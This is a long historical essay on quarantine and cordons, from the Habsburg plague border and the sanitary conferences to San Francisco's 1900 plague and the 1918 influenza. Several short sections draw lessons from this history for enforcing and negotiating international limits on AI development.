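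In 1768 Vienna approved markets where people could trade without touching. Ottoman sellers entered a fenced triangle that was open only on their side, and an officer watched as the two sides exchanged grain, salt and animals. Buyers dropped their coins into warm vinegar, and livestock swam through a river or a ditch. In the 1830s the authorities also let border residents make day trips to the Ottoman side without quarantine if a customs official went with them to make sure they touched no one.

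Traders complained about the delays throughout. By the 1760s cotton and wool could spend up to 168 days in quarantine, and in 1769 the government's health council admitted this was absurd. Adam Chenot, a physician who had watched plague cases at the Transylvanian stations, thought the disease spread only through contact with sick people or clothes they had recently worn. He proposed ending quarantine in healthy times. Emperor Joseph II, who wanted more trade, supported him, but the medical faculty in Vienna rejected the plan six times. The chancellor, Kaunitz, feared that the Italian states would consider such rules too lax. In 1785 Joseph reduced the quarantine for people but kept it unchanged for goods. He never formally enacted the change or applied it in the ports, because he wanted to avoid alarming other governments.

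### Did the cordon keep plague out?

According to Bronza, some Austrian historians credit the cordon with "saving all of Europe". The evidence is much better for the Habsburg lands than for the rest of the continent.

The Habsburg lands had no major outbreak of plague between the founding of the permanent cordon and 1737, when war with the Ottomans forced the army to abandon its posts. Plague then reached Buda and the edge of Lower Austria. The epidemic ended once peace came and Vienna set up new stations. War could account for much of this by itself, because armies and refugees spread disease whether or not anyone is guarding a border. Venetian Dalmatia is a useful comparison because it also bordered Bosnia but had cordons only in emergencies. Plague broke out there in 1731, 1733, 1763, 1766, 1771 and 1783. Bronza states that plague never appeared in the Habsburg lands after 1763, which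 is slightly too strong, because there was an outbreak in Srem, opposite Belgrade, in 1795–96, though officials contained it. The most direct evidence is the case of the three servants at Zemun, which shows that infected goods were arriving and that a station caught at least one batch.

The permanent cordon came too late to explain why plague disappeared from Europe as a whole. Plague had disappeared from Spain, Italy and Portugal by about the 1670s, apart from later isolated outbreaks, and from Scandinavia and the Baltic after 1715. *A step forward toward solving the main mysteries* (Alfani, 2023) lists other possible causes, including changes in the animals that carried the disease, mutation of the bacterium, better hygiene and better public health.

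Guarding the border could have ended plague in western Europe only if the disease had to arrive from outside each time, rather than surviving there between epidemics. Alfani finds it reasonable to think that western and central Europe had no lasting reservoir among wild rodents, which would make re-importation important. Early studies of ancient DNA, however, suggest that some strains had been in the West for more than a century, and Slack concludes from them that quarantine cannot have banished the disease entirely. *Eighteenth century Yersinia pestis genomes* warns that any single explanation is probably too simple. The cordon probably spared the Habsburg lands several epidemics, but there is no good reason to credit it with more than that.

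### Moscow, 1771

Russia had only temporary quarantines. Soldiers fighting the Ottomans in Moldavia encountered plague in 1770, and by September 1771 it was killing hundreds of people a day in Moscow. Officials closed workshops and public baths, took the sick and their families to quarantine houses, and burned their belongings. Crowds gathered to pray before an icon at one of the city gates. Archbishop Ambrosius feared that they would infect one another and tried to remove the icon and the box of offerings, but a rumour spread that he was stealing the money. Rioters sacked his Kremlin residence, found him in a monastery the next day, and beat him to death. They also attacked quarantine houses. Troops killed about a hundred people before order returned.

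Catherine the Great sent Grigory Orlov to take charge. He had the ringleaders hanged, but he also provided food and work, and gave people money and clothes when they left hospital. The plague was already declining as the weather grew colder, so it is hard to tell how much these measures slowed the disease. The aid did give people a reason to cooperate, which officials had failed to do when they burned families' possessions without compensation.

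### Cholera crosses the lines

Cholera reached European Russia from Asia in 1829 and Moscow in September 1830. Doctors there had never treated it, and governments used the methods they knew from plague. Russian troops and peasants blocked roads and river crossings. In 1831 Prussia closed its eastern frontier, and Austria set up cordons against infected Polish and Russian territory.

These measures were badly suited to the disease. People catch cholera mainly from water or food contaminated with faeces. Many infected people feel well, so inspectors let them through, and rivers can carry the disease past guards. Russian soldiers also brought it into Poland in 1831 when they marched in to put down the uprising there.

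The guards often had little idea what they were doing. The poet Alexander Pushkin, trying to travel to Moscow in the autumn of 1830, met peasants with clubs at a river crossing. By his account, neither he nor they quite understood why they were there, and they ferried him across for a silver rouble. Cholera reached Berlin by the end of August 1831 and Vienna in September. It had already killed Field Marshal Gneisenau, who commanded the Prussian army on the Polish frontier.

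The cordons cut people off from work and markets, and hospital patients often died. Many people concluded that doctors and officials were poisoning the poor. In Tambov, south-east of Moscow, a crowd seized the governor in November 1830. In St Petersburg in June 1831, rioters stormed a cholera hospital on the Haymarket and killed a doctor, and Tsar Nicholas I went to the square to face the crowd. The worst violence in Russia came that July at Staraya Russa and in the surrounding military settlements, where soldiers and settlers killed more than a hundred officers, doctors and others they suspected of poisoning. These settlements combined soldiering with farming, as the Habsburg Military Border did, and the revolt shows that this arrangement did not guarantee obedience.

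In July 1831, a crowd in the Prussian city of Königsberg, angry about cholera restrictions and the burial rules for victims, attacked the police headquarters, and several people died when the authorities regained control. In north-eastern Hungary, peasants believed that the disinfectants officials had distributed were poison meant to reduce the population. Tens of thousands joined a revolt against landowners and officials that summer, and the government executed more than a hundred rebels. Cholera killed more than 200,000 people in Hungary that year.

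Governments relented within months. Moscow lifted its cordon before the end of 1830. After the Haymarket riot, the authorities in St Petersburg allowed more of the sick to stay at home. Prussia began to dismantle its inland barriers in September 1831, once cholera was in the capital and they had little left to protect, and Austria relaxed its own that autumn. The riots made the barriers harder to maintain, but governments could also see that the barriers had not stopped cholera, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decisions.

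Riots also broke out in cities without cordons, so the cordons were not the only cause. In April 1832 Parisians killed several people they suspected of poisoning food and drink. In Liverpool that summer crowds attacked doctors, whom they accused of taking patients to be dissected. People in both cities already distrusted doctors and officials, and their fear led to violence without a cordon. Elsewhere, cordons added hunger and lost wages to that fear.

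### The end of the Habsburg cordon

Promitzer's *From the "Plague Front" to sanitary buffer states* dates the sudden collapse of trust in quarantines and cordons to 1831. Yet the Habsburg cordon against the Ottomans lasted decades longer. Plague was still a danger in the Balkans, and the guards had work besides quarantine. Tkalac wrote that their main job in the 1830s was to stop people smuggling tobacco, salt, coffee and sugar, which cost half as much on the Ottoman side.

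The medical reasons for the cordon then disappeared. The Ottoman government introduced its own quarantines in 1838, and plague was gone from the Balkans by 1840 and from Egypt by 1844. Meanwhile steamships had made journeys much shorter, so a wait of several weeks seemed longer. *Quarantine on the Danube*, an article of 1838, reprinted a traveller's account of the station at Orsova and called the procedure a "ridiculous mummery", although plague had been raging in Constantinople when she left. The treaty that ended the Crimean War in 1856 freed the Danube from permanent quarantines. Vienna abolished the Military Border in stages between 1851 and 1881. Rothenberg ends his history of the cordon in 1871, by which time guards had stayed at their posts for about thirty years after plague left the Balkans.

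### Doctors, merchants and geography

After 1831 many physicians decided that cholera was not contagious and came from filth or bad air. In an influential explanation, *Anticontagionism between 1821 and 1867* (1948), the historian Erwin Ackerknecht argued that the evidence on each side was about equally strong, so doctors' political and economic sympathies decided which side they took. Quarantine cost merchants and manufacturers money and gave officials power over people's movements. Liberals therefore had reasons to welcome a theory that implied quarantine was pointless, while conservatives and army officers tended to favour the view that cholera was contagious. Ackerknecht did not accuse the doctors of dishonesty, and many of them risked their lives to test their views.

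In *Contagion and the State in Europe, 1830–1930* (1999), a comparison of policy in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, Peter Baldwin replied that a country's place on an epidemic's route mattered more than its politics. The countries it reached first tried cordons, and those further west could watch them fail. Autocratic Prussia, which had no national parliament, gave up its strictest measures within months, and liberal Britain at first prepared strict measures of its own, the opposite of what their politics would predict. Coastlines, trade routes and administrative capacity also affected what a government could attempt.

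The Habsburg record supports parts of both arguments. The monarchy built a permanent cordon because it had no sea or steppe between its core provinces and the plague, which fits Baldwin's account. But an emperor who wanted more trade shortened the quarantine over the objections of his own medical faculty, even though he was an absolute ruler rather than a liberal. Commercial interests could influence health policy under either kind of government, and could do so more easily when doctors disagreed, as they did far more about cholera than about plague.

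### Enforcing an AI moratorium for decades

The Habsburg cordon lasted because the government and its doctors agreed that plague was dangerous and because the army wanted the border regiments anyway. *Perceptions of plague in eighteenth-century Europe* (Slack, 2021) found that European governments were unanimous in insisting on rigid quarantine. There is no such agreement about advanced AI. Even Amodei and Lifland, who both fear a catastrophe, disagree about whether to pause. Companies that stand to lose money from a moratorium could take a side in this existing scientific dispute instead of having to invent one. A disaster might bring agreement, but nobody should want to reach it that way, and plague had killed Europeans for nearly four centuries before the permanent cordon.

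An inspectorate that only looked for forbidden training runs would be an easy target for budget cuts after ten quiet years. It would be safer from cuts if the same people also enforced export controls on chips or protected models from theft. But a second purpose can arouse suspicion. In the 1750s Vienna wanted to build a preliminary quarantine station near Belgrade, which would have kept trade open during epidemics. The Ottomans blocked it for years because its palisades and trenches could have served as fortifications. China would have similar reasons to suspect American inspectors of collecting commercial or military secrets.

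Vienna also got its guards almost free by making military service hereditary, which no democracy could copy. An AI moratorium would need far fewer people to enforce it unless training spread to many small sites. If it did, inspectors would have the same problem as the Transylvanian guards, who could stop strangers on the main roads but not local people who knew the paths.

Rules designed for an earlier danger failed against cholera because guards looking for sick travellers could not stop a disease that healthy people and rivers carried. A moratorium based only on pre-training compute could fail in the same way. One widely reported breach might then discredit even the parts that still worked. The Habsburg authorities could change the length of quarantine as news came in and open markets when a closure caused hunger. Those enforcing a moratorium would need similar powers to revise its thresholds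 and permit safe uses, though companies would press for every exception.

An AI moratorium would depend on other countries taking part in a way the cordon did not. The cordon protected the Habsburg lands for decades while the Ottomans had no quarantine of their own, but a country that stopped developing AI on its own would still be exposed to whatever others built.

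## The sanitary conferences and the first treaties, 1851–1938

In July 1851 delegates from eleven European states and the Ottoman Empire met in Paris to agree on common quarantine rules for the Mediterranean. They all feared cholera, and their merchants were tired of rules that differed from port to port. *The globalization of public health* (Fidler 2001) describes how merchants pressed their governments to negotiate because they bore most of the cost of quarantine. According to Gavi's *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy*, the conference's president hoped for "important services to the trade and shipping of the Mediterranean" as well as protection for public health.

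The delegates talked for nearly six months and drafted a convention and 137 articles of regulations. Only France, Portugal and Sardinia ratified the convention, and the last two later withdrew. Governments reached no working agreement at the next five International Sanitary Conferences, and succeeded only at the seventh, in Venice in 1892.

### Why agreement took forty years

In 1851 the delegates could not agree whether cholera passed between people. Britain's medical delegate, John Sutherland, blamed filth and bad air, while several Mediterranean states insisted on quarantine. Each government had sent a doctor and a diplomat with separate votes. Two delegates from one country could therefore vote against each other, and their governments had little reason to feel bound by the result. The organisers invited only diplomats to the second conference, in 1859, to avoid long scientific debates.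 The diplomats produced another draft that never took effect.

Norman Howard-Jones, whose *The Scientific Background of the International Sanitary Conferences* (1975) is still the standard account, blamed much of the conferences' failure on ignorance about how cholera spread. Ignorance explains the failures of the 1850s better than the later ones. Most delegates at Constantinople in 1866 accepted that travellers carried cholera and that it came from India. Delegates at Vienna in 1874 agreed unanimously that people could transmit it. The German bacteriologist Robert Koch identified the bacterium in Egypt in 1883 and found it again in Calcutta a few months later. He then attended the 1885 conference at Rome, which also failed.

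By then Britain's shipping was a larger obstacle to agreement than the science. The Suez Canal, opened in 1869, had expanded trade and pilgrimage, and Ersoy, Gungor and Akpinar's *International Sanitary Conferences from the Ottoman perspective (1851–1938)* counts it among the causes of the century's epidemics. About three quarters of the tonnage using the canal in the 1880s was British, so delays there cost Britain the most. At the Rome conference, the British delegates refused inspections of ships sailing directly to Britain, arguing that these ships endangered no other country.

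*Pandemics and the politics of difference* (Huber, 2020) says that Britain promoted the theory that cholera was not contagious because it suited British trade, and even prevented bacteriological research in India. But British officials also had some evidence for their position. Britain had spent heavily on drains and clean water, and its ports had largely replaced quarantine with medical inspection and isolation of the sick. The country had not had a major cholera epidemic since 1866.

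Other governments suspected that Britain was risking their safety for profit. After British troops occupied Egypt in 1882, the authorities there relaxed the rules for ships from India, and the following summer cholera killed more than 50,000 people in Egypt. The French blamed British ships. The British said the disease had arisen locally, and nobody proved where it came from. British officials also thought France was using quarantine to hold up their trade. France and Germany had been at war in 1870–71 and still quarrelled openly at Rome, but according to Huber both wanted to "force England to reckon with Europe a little more". The Rome conference adjourned so that delegates could consult their governments, and never met again.

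These disputes were part of the reason for the failure to ratify. Another was that a government that relaxed its quarantine before its neighbours did risked having them treat its ships as a danger, as Kaunitz had feared in Vienna a century earlier. A treaty that only three states had ratified did nothing to prevent this.

Merchants had wanted cheaper quarantine throughout these forty years, so their pressure cannot explain why governments agreed when they did. In *Disease, Diplomacy and International Commerce*, Harrison considers commercial pressure the main stimulus to quarantine reform but not enough to explain why most European states came to want cooperation, so he puts special emphasis on diplomacy. The events of 1892 fit that view, because the breakthrough came from a bargain between governments and not from a new discovery about cholera.

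### Suez in 1892

Austria-Hungary negotiated a compromise with Britain in 1891, and the delegates at Venice amended and signed it in January 1892, less than a month after convening. It covered only cholera on the Suez Canal route.

Under the convention, a ship with a doctor and a disinfecting stove on board could pass through the canal "in quarantine", meaning nobody could leave it and it could not touch any harbour or shore. Military patrols watched the banks. Pilots and guards had to go aboard to take the ship through, and officials then kept them under observation in a floating quarantine station. The ship had to telegraph every port it planned to visit, and any of them could refuse to let it land. If anyone on board had cholera, officials could quickly check and disinfect the ship at Moses' Wells, a station about six miles from Suez with room for fifty passengers.

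This gave Britain fast passage and gave the Mediterranean states an inspection and a warning. The length of the voyage also helped. Steamers from Bombay took more than a week to reach Suez, and cholera usually appears within five days of infection, so a ship that arrived without cases was probably free of it. Delegates could accept that reasoning without settling every question about the disease.

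Enforcement was less thorough than the rules suggest. Many observers agreed that captains would do all they could to avoid checks that cost money or annoyed their wealthier passengers, and Huber calls the control of traffic "to a certain extent fictitious". Medical checks fell mostly on third-class passengers and the crew, while first-class passengers could expect to travel without interruption. Cholera could infect people in any class, though crowding and bad water made it more likely below deck. Stokers and sailors who left their ships at Suez were another gap in the controls. Officials sent them to Moses' Wells for disinfection and then by train to Port Said, at the other end of the canal, and notified the consul by telegram. Warships were entirely exempt from the international rules.

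### Reports in exchange for limits

Seven months after the Venice conference, cholera reached Hamburg. It had come through Russia, bypassing the new controls at Suez. In *Death in Hamburg* (1987), the historian Richard Evans showed that the city's merchant-dominated government delayed announcing the outbreak for fear that quarantine would hurt trade. The steamer *Moravia* left for New York with a clean bill of health, and 22 people died on the crossing. About 8,600 people died in Hamburg.

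Hamburg had been tempted to keep quiet because other countries could answer a report of cholera with any restriction they liked, for as long as they liked. Governments met at Dresden in March 1893 to deal with this problem. Under the convention they agreed there, a government had to notify the others promptly of an outbreak and keep them informed of its course. In exchange, the others accepted limits on their response. They could apply restrictions only to the affected district, not to the whole country, and had to lift them soon after the last case. They had to admit a ship without cases even if it came from an infected port. If a ship had cholera aboard, they could keep its healthy passengers under observation for no more than five days. On land, they could stop travellers who showed symptoms but could not quarantine everyone else.

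The later conventions extended this bargain to other diseases and routes.

| Convention | What it added | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Venice, 1892 | Controls on cholera in the Suez Canal | The compromise on British shipping |
| Dresden, 1893 | Reports of cholera in exchange for limits on restrictions | The Hamburg epidemic |
| Paris, 1894 | Inspection of pilgrims before departure and controls in the Red Sea and Persian Gulf | Cholera at Mecca in 1893 |
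| Venice, 1897 | Rules for plague | Discovery of the plague bacterium in 1894 and the Bombay epidemic of 1896 |
| Paris, 1903 | One text in place of the previous four, with measures against rats on ships | Evidence that rats spread plague |
| Paris, 1912 | Rules for yellow fever | Proof in 1900 that mosquitoes carry it |
| Paris, 1926 | Rules for smallpox and typhus, and reports to a permanent office in Paris | Epidemics during and after the First World War |
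| Paris, 1938 | Transfer of the Alexandria board's duties to Egypt | The end of foreigners' legal privileges in Egypt |

The convention of 1903 refined the bargain by making early reporting less damaging to the country that reported. Governments had to announce the first confirmed case of plague or cholera, but other governments could not restrict the affected district until there were signs that the disease was spreading locally.

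None of the conventions gave anyone the power to punish a government for not reporting an outbreak, or to send inspectors into its cities to look for unreported cases. States complied mainly because they wanted the same treatment from others, and because consuls and newspapers might reveal an outbreak anyway. The International Health Regulations of 1969 were nevertheless based on the same exchange, in which states reported outbreaks and other states limited their restrictions in return.

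The conventions probably did not save many lives. Fidler finds that domestic sanitary reform did more than treaties to reduce deaths from infectious disease in many Western countries. Koch argued in 1894 that the cholera treaties were superfluous because each country should "seize cholera by the throat and stamp it out". He had good evidence from Hamburg, which drew unfiltered water from the Elbe. Neighbouring Altona filtered its supply and had far fewer cases, even though people moved freely between the two. The treaties were also slow to adapt to new knowledge and patterns of trade, and in 1947 the US State Department complained that many states were bound only by obsolete conventions or by none. But the conventions were also meant to keep trade moving during epidemics, and deaths are a poor measure of whether they did.

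### The boards at Alexandria and Constantinople

European governments wanted to stop cholera before it reached Europe. Britain had blocked any serious intervention in India, so these governments relied on Ottoman and Egyptian territory as a buffer. Two boards ran the quarantines there. Muhammad Ali, the ruler of Egypt, had asked the foreign consuls in Alexandria to organise one during the cholera epidemic of 1831, and the Ottoman sultan set up the other in Constantinople in 1838. Both boards needed foreign members because treaties called the capitulations exempted Europeans from much of local law. An Ottoman official, for example, could not easily detain a French ship unless France had agreed to the rule.

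Over time the foreign members came to dominate. Huber reports that they made up most of the Ottoman board, while the Ottoman Empire and Egypt paid for most of the system. In 1892 the European powers also cut the number of Egyptian seats on the Alexandria board, which reduced Egypt's influence over its own ports. They did this partly because they suspected that Britain, as the occupier, controlled how the Egyptians voted.

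Delegates from the region made their resentment plain. At Constantinople in 1866, the Persian diplomat Mirza Malkom Khan apologised, with heavy irony, for failing to follow the Europeans' arguments and asked them to be lenient with a man from the centre of Asia. In 1894, the Ottoman delegate sat silently through the whole Paris conference, then told his British counterpart that he had been boiling inside at its claim to legislate for an independent empire.

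The Ottoman government suffered under these arrangements, but it also had its own reasons to keep cholera from India out of Arabia, and it became important in putting the international measures into practice. It objected mainly to who gave the orders. The Treaty of Lausanne abolished the Constantinople board in 1923, and the new Turkish Republic took over its work. Egypt did not gain similar control until the conference of 1938.

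### Pilgrims in the Red Sea

In 1865 cholera killed around 15,000 pilgrims at Mecca, and survivors carried it to Egypt, from where it spread to Europe. Earlier pilgrims had travelled so slowly, by caravan or sailing boat, that an outbreak usually ended before they got home. Steamships removed this natural quarantine. European delegates complained about quarantine for their own merchants but readily approved a compulsory fifteen days for pilgrims, over the objections of Muslim delegates. The danger was real, but pilgrims were also a convenient group to restrict, because delaying them did little harm to European trade and British and French officials already distrusted the pilgrimage as a meeting place for opponents of colonial rule.

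The Alexandria board opened a station in 1877 at al-Tur, on the Sinai coast, for pilgrims returning north. Staff made them undress, disinfected their clothes and luggage, gave each a sterilised shirt and sent them to wash. During an epidemic, they then went by train to guarded sections of a hundred tents each, enclosed by wire fences three metres high. An empty section separated each group from the next. Pilgrims had to stay until fifteen days after the last case in their section, so one new case could restart the wait for hundreds of healthy people.

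John Long, the British consul general, boasted that the station could process more than 100 pilgrims an hour. At that rate, a ship with 1,000 aboard would have taken about ten hours, and several ships often arrived close together. Armand Ruffer, the president of the board, was proud of the laboratory and disinfecting machines and wrote that the pilgrims were "so to speak, in our power". But he mocked the "gentlemen sitting comfortably in Venice" who had ordered the disinfection of thousands of people. Many pilgrims had diarrhoea from other causes, and his staff could not test them all for cholera. He concluded that the only real safeguard was to watch pilgrims after they got home, which the board at Suez could not do.

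Pilgrims described a different place, complaining of brackish water, bad food, too few tents and fees for their own detention. Mohammad Sadiq, an Egyptian, found a decaying corpse in one of the tents. Mohammad Hosayn Farahani, a Persian, thought the fees exorbitant and noted that travellers could easily get round the rules. Sultan Jahan Begam, of the ruling family of the Indian state of Bhopal, hoped that her loyalty to the British government would exempt her. Like Ruffer's doubts, these accounts suggest that the system worked much less well than diplomats in Europe believed, though they can't show what share of pilgrims escaped quarantine.

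Egyptian troops had to put down a revolt at al-Tur in its first year. In 1893 its director asked for help when the camp, designed for 6,000 pilgrims, held more than 12,000 and five more ships were on the way. Two years later, attackers outside Jeddah shot at a group of foreign consuls and killed the British vice-consul, Abdur Razzack, an Indian Muslim doctor who had worked on pilgrim health. Crowds in the region also wrecked disinfecting equipment. Contemporaries disagreed about the motive for the killing, because local people had several grievances against the consuls and the Ottoman government, including the sanitary measures. As in the cholera riots of 1831, people who gained little from the controls and had no say in them treated those who ran them as enemies.

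### A first agreement on AI

The broad draft of 1851 failed and the narrow convention of 1892 succeeded, which suggests that governments should not wait for a complete treaty on AI. They could begin with the largest data centres, for example, as the delegates at Venice began with the Suez Canal. They also would not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Many British officials still doubted contagion in 1892, but they could agree on what an inspector should check at Suez. The United States and China might similarly agree to inspect very large training runs while disagreeing about where those runs could lead.

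AI is developing too fast for governments to take forty years to agree, as they did on quarantine. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the computing capacity of the largest data centre would double about eight times in five years, the gap between the conventions of 1892 and 1897. But governments spent most of those forty years defending interests that a workable compromise might have reconciled earlier. Once they had one, they took less than a month to agree at Venice and about five weeks at Dresden. Preparing inspection methods and draft terms in advance could therefore save a great deal of time, but it could not create the political will, which at Dresden came from thousands of deaths in a rich European port.

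A narrow agreement also leaves other routes open. Europe guarded Suez while cholera came through Russia, but it could recover from that mistake and write a better convention the next year. One such gap might be enough to defeat a halt to AI development. Partial agreements therefore suit pacing better than a halt, because each one may reduce the risk somewhat.

The bargain struck at Dresden could be useful under either approach. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability has good reason to hide it if disclosure means an indefinite shutdown while its competitors continue. Governments could promise that a prompt report would lead to no more than a fixed set of measures, such as a short suspension and an outside investigation. The limit on those measures would be hard to set. Five days was enough for cholera, but AI has no incubation period to guide the choice, and a limit set too low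 would force regulators to release a system they still had reason to fear.

Britain joined only after obtaining special terms for its ships, and navies stayed outside the rules. The exemption for warships did limited damage because most of the traffic that might carry cholera was commercial. A powerful state would probably ask for a similar exemption for its military AI projects. Such a project could train the system that a moratorium was meant to prevent, so granting the exemption to win the state's agreement could make the treaty useless.

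## San Francisco's plague and the 1918 influenza: consent, timing and cost

The plague pandemic that had prompted governments to meet in Venice in 1897 reached San Francisco in 1900. On 6 March a city doctor noticed strange swellings on the body of Chick Gin, a 41-year-old man who had died in the basement of a Chinatown hotel. Police surrounded Chinatown that night and let only white people through. Two days later the *San Francisco Chronicle* announced a "Plague Fake", as Lawler (2020) recounts in *When bubonic plague first struck America, officials tried to cover it up*. Businesses complained, and on 9 March the city's board of health lifted the cordon.

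On 11 March Joseph Kinyoun, the federal quarantine officer for the port, confirmed that Gin had died of plague. More deaths followed. In a telegram that month, Kinyoun (1900) reported that after a two-week delay the board had agreed to house-to-house inspections but had no money for them.

### Two quarantines in court

On 18 May, after several more deaths, the board of health declared that the city had plague. Three days later Walter Wyman, the US surgeon general, ordered railways and shipping companies to refuse "Asiatics" who lacked a certificate from Kinyoun. To get one, Chinese residents had to accept an injection of Haffkine's vaccine, a new preparation with severe side effects. About 25,000 of the city's 350,000 people were Chinese. Residents who were not Asian could come and go freely.

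A Chinese resident named Wong Wai sued, and three federal judges sided with him. In *Wong Wai v. Williamson* (Morrow, 1900), Judge William Morrow found that the city's legislators had passed no rules for the board to enforce, and that the restrictions were "boldly directed against the Asiatic or Mongolian race as a class". Lawyers for the officials said that Chinese people caught plague more easily, but offered no evidence. The officials were also giving the vaccine to people leaving an infected place. Wyman's own instructions reserved it for people about to enter one, because it could kill someone who already had the disease.

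The board tried again at once, and on 29 May it quarantined 12 blocks of Chinatown, with more than 10,000 residents, under a new city ordinance. The order covered everyone inside the boundary streets, but in practice the line ran behind some houses to leave out people who were not Chinese. Jew Ho, a grocer at 926 Stockton Street who had lost his customers from outside the district, sued on behalf of himself and his Chinese neighbours.

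Morrow ended this quarantine on 15 June. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (Morrow, 1900) he reasoned that health officers should isolate an infected house from its neighbours, so that the disease reached as few people as possible. The board had instead enclosed thousands of healthy people with any who were infected and let them all mix. It had not claimed to find plague in every block. Morrow also held that the board had enforced the ordinance "with an evil eye and an unequal hand", a phrase from an earlier Supreme Court ruling on San Francisco's treatment of Chinese laundries.

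Together, the two opinions required a quarantine to have a basis in law, a real connection to the danger and no more severity than the danger called for. Officials also had to apply it equally to people in the same circumstances. Morrow did not require them to prove that there was an epidemic. He said that he personally doubted there was any plague, but he declined to decide the question because reputable doctors disagreed and because a health board had a duty to act even on suspicion. His injunction let the board quarantine any place it had reason to believe was infected. Lawler writes that Morrow ruled the evidence of plague insufficient, but Morrow made no such ruling.

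Morrow was wrong to doubt the plague, and some of his medical reasoning was also wrong. Bubonic plague spreads mainly through the fleas of infected rats, so confining people together was less dangerous than he thought. But rats could cross a police line, so the cordon was an even poorer defence than he realised.

The cordons also gave Chinese residents a reason to hide their sick. *Annotations* (1902), published in the journal *The Hospital* that December, noted that San Francisco had reported more than 30 plague cases in seven months and the same number of deaths. Some plague patients in India survived, so the writer inferred that families in San Francisco were hiding patients until they were dying or dead. Some survivors may also have gone unrecorded because of poor diagnosis, but inspectors in 1903 had heard claims that sick people were leaving for other towns to avoid inspection.

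### How the denial ended

California's governor, Henry Gage, denied that there was any plague. In January 1901 he accused Kinyoun of injecting a corpse with imported bacteria. When the US Treasury sent three outside scientists to investigate, Gage protested to President McKinley, and the Treasury agreed to keep their findings secret if he would clean up Chinatown. The scientists found six new cases. Meanwhile, a Californian delegation that included Southern Pacific Railroad executives had gone to Washington to negotiate, according to Marzorati's *Need for Alarm* (2013). The government transferred Kinyoun to Detroit.

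California's board of health first admitted that there was plague and then reversed itself. N. K. Foster, who became its secretary in 1903, later recalled that this angered health officers in the eastern states, who began to hear exaggerated stories of people dropping dead in the streets. His memoir is among the accounts collected in US Deadly Events' *1900-1904 — May-Feb, Bubonic Plague, San Francisco, CA*.

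In October 1902, health boards from across North America called for a conference on the outbreak. Wyman visited San Francisco that December and described his talks there in *Plague Conference* (1903), published in Public Health Reports, the federal health service's journal. Gage stood by his denial. Governor-elect George Pardee, a physician, promised his full support, and Mayor Eugene Schmitz admitted in front of a witness that the disease was plague.

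The conference met in Washington on 19 January 1903, with delegates from 21 states and territories. They declared the presence of plague "established beyond debate" and blamed Gage and the state board for obstruction. They could draw on evidence from outside California. Laboratories in seven other cities had examined material from San Francisco, and a person in Ann Arbor, Michigan, had accidentally caught plague while making vaccine from a Californian culture.

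The full proceedings in Public Health Reports show that the delegates disagreed about how hard to push California. John Fulton of Maryland wanted a resolution warning against landing soldiers at San Francisco, because the city was competing with ports in Washington state for the army's transport traffic. He said openly that the aim was to inspire fear. Henry Bracken of Minnesota wanted inspections on every railway leaving California if the authorities there failed to act. Joseph White, Wyman's assistant, thought that punishing the state for its past conduct would cause resentment, and that promising to leave its trade alone if it cooperated would achieve more. The delegates postponed both proposals to their next meeting, which gave California a few months to avoid the penalties.

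The threat of quarantine took two weeks to bring cooperation. On 2 February a committee representing seven Californian business organisations cited the threat and urged Governor Pardee and Mayor Schmitz to work with the federal health service. The two men and the business leaders signed a public statement, which Public Health Reports printed in *Resolutions Concerning the Plague Situation in San Francisco* (1903). They still conceded only grudgingly that plague had existed "to a limited extent" in Chinatown, and they promised that there was no present or future danger.

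Officials changed what they did more than what they said. Within days they drew up a plan for at least a year of work, under which the state paid for inspectors and interpreters, the city killed rats and disinfected infected buildings, and the federal service ran the laboratory. The Chinese Consolidated Benevolent Association offered to help when families would not let inspectors in to see patients. By mid-February inspectors had visited 1,900 rooms in a single week, according to *Report on rats examined in Chinatown for plague infection* (Public Health Reports, 1903). The June conference passed a resolution of confidence instead of a quarantine. The last patient died in February 1904. The historian Howard Markel counts 121 cases and 113 deaths in San Francisco, and 107 of the dead were Chinese.

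The threat of a quarantine was not the only reason for the change. Pardee had won his election before the conference met, and as a doctor he might have acted without the threat. The evidence that it influenced the business leaders is stronger, because they named it in their resolution. For three years many of them had thought that admitting to plague would cost them trade, but by February 1903 denying it looked likely to cost them more.

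### Two Samoas in 1918

The 1918 influenza moved much faster than plague. It spread through the air, often before people knew they were ill, and killed tens of millions worldwide. American Samoa was one of the few places that kept it out, while the neighbouring islands of Western Samoa suffered one of the highest death rates anywhere.

New Zealand occupied Western Samoa, then a German colony, in 1914. On 7 November 1918 the steamer *Talune* reached the port of Apia from Auckland with sick passengers. Authorities in Fiji had quarantined the ship on its way, but those in Apia let the passengers land. About 8,500 people died, roughly 22% of the population, most within two months.

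American Samoa, less than 130 kilometres to the east, recorded no influenza deaths. Its governor, the naval officer John Poyer, learned of the epidemic by radio and quarantined arriving ships. Samoans patrolled the shore to stop boats from the other islands. When Poyer held back mail from Apia, Robert Logan, the New Zealand administrator there, broke off radio contact. Poyer had offered medical help, but Logan did not accept it.

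Poyer had unusual advantages. American Samoa had only about 8,000 people and one main harbour, Pago Pago, which the US Navy ran. He could close it without asking a legislature or negotiating with shipowners. The islands grew much of their own food, and few ships called. The naval garrison could not watch every beach, so he also needed the Samoans' cooperation, which he got while reports of the deaths in Apia were arriving. Western Samoa had more people and more trade with Auckland, but it was also remote. Its military administrator could have stopped the *Talune*, but New Zealand had not warned him about the epidemic.

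Two neighbouring territories are too few to show how well quarantine works in general. In *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (2008), McLeod, Baker and colleagues compared 11 jurisdictions and found that four had delayed or excluded the disease through strict maritime quarantine: American Samoa, mainland Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia. All four had lower death rates than the rest. Influenza eventually reached Australia, so a large territory with many ports could gain time and save lives even without keeping the disease out for good.

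### Closures in 43 American cities

Cities on the American mainland could not seal themselves off. They closed schools, theatres and churches, banned gatherings, and isolated the sick. The best-known study of these measures, Markel and colleagues' *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918–1919 Influenza Pandemic* (2007), used weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza in 43 large cities between September 1918 and February 1919. Subtracting the number normal for the season left about 115,000 excess deaths.

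They measured how quickly a city acted by counting the days from when its death rate reached twice the normal level to its first restriction. The number was negative if the city acted earlier. They measured duration by adding up the days each type of restriction was in force, so closing schools and banning gatherings for the same 30 days counted as 60 days.

| City | Response time (days) | Total days of restrictions | Excess deaths per 100,000 people |
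|---|---|---|---|
| New York | −11 | 73 | 452 |
| St Louis | 1 | 143 | 358 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 | 53 | 807 |
| Philadelphia | 8 | 51 | 748 |
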